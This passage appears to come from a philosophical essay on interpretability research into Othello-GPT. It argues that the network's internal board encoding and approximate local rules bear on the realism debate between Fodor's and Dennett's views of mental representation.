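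But the inner evidence does not always pick one of the rival descriptions. After a list of moves that is legal in both games, the network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip encodes something about both boards, along with an estimate of which game is being played. This description is definite, and it is more useful than "it takes D4 to be white" or "it takes D4 to be black", neither of which is simply correct. Since a probe from one game can edit the board of the other, the shared part of the encoding does not belong to either game in particular. Components in the fourth and fifth layers connect it to a particular set of rules.

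The local rules also fit poorly with Fodor's picture of an orderly inner process obscured by noise. In Othello-GPT, the neuron that responds to A4, B4 and C4 uses the same calculation to produce correct updates in some positions and incorrect ones in others, and other neurons compensate for its errors. There is no exact version of the rules underneath these errors. This is closer to the bars that emerged from majority votes in Dennett's later frames. A realist can still point to the encoded board, which is orderly enough to edit, but has to accept that approximate rules produce it and that its accuracy comes from their combined effect.
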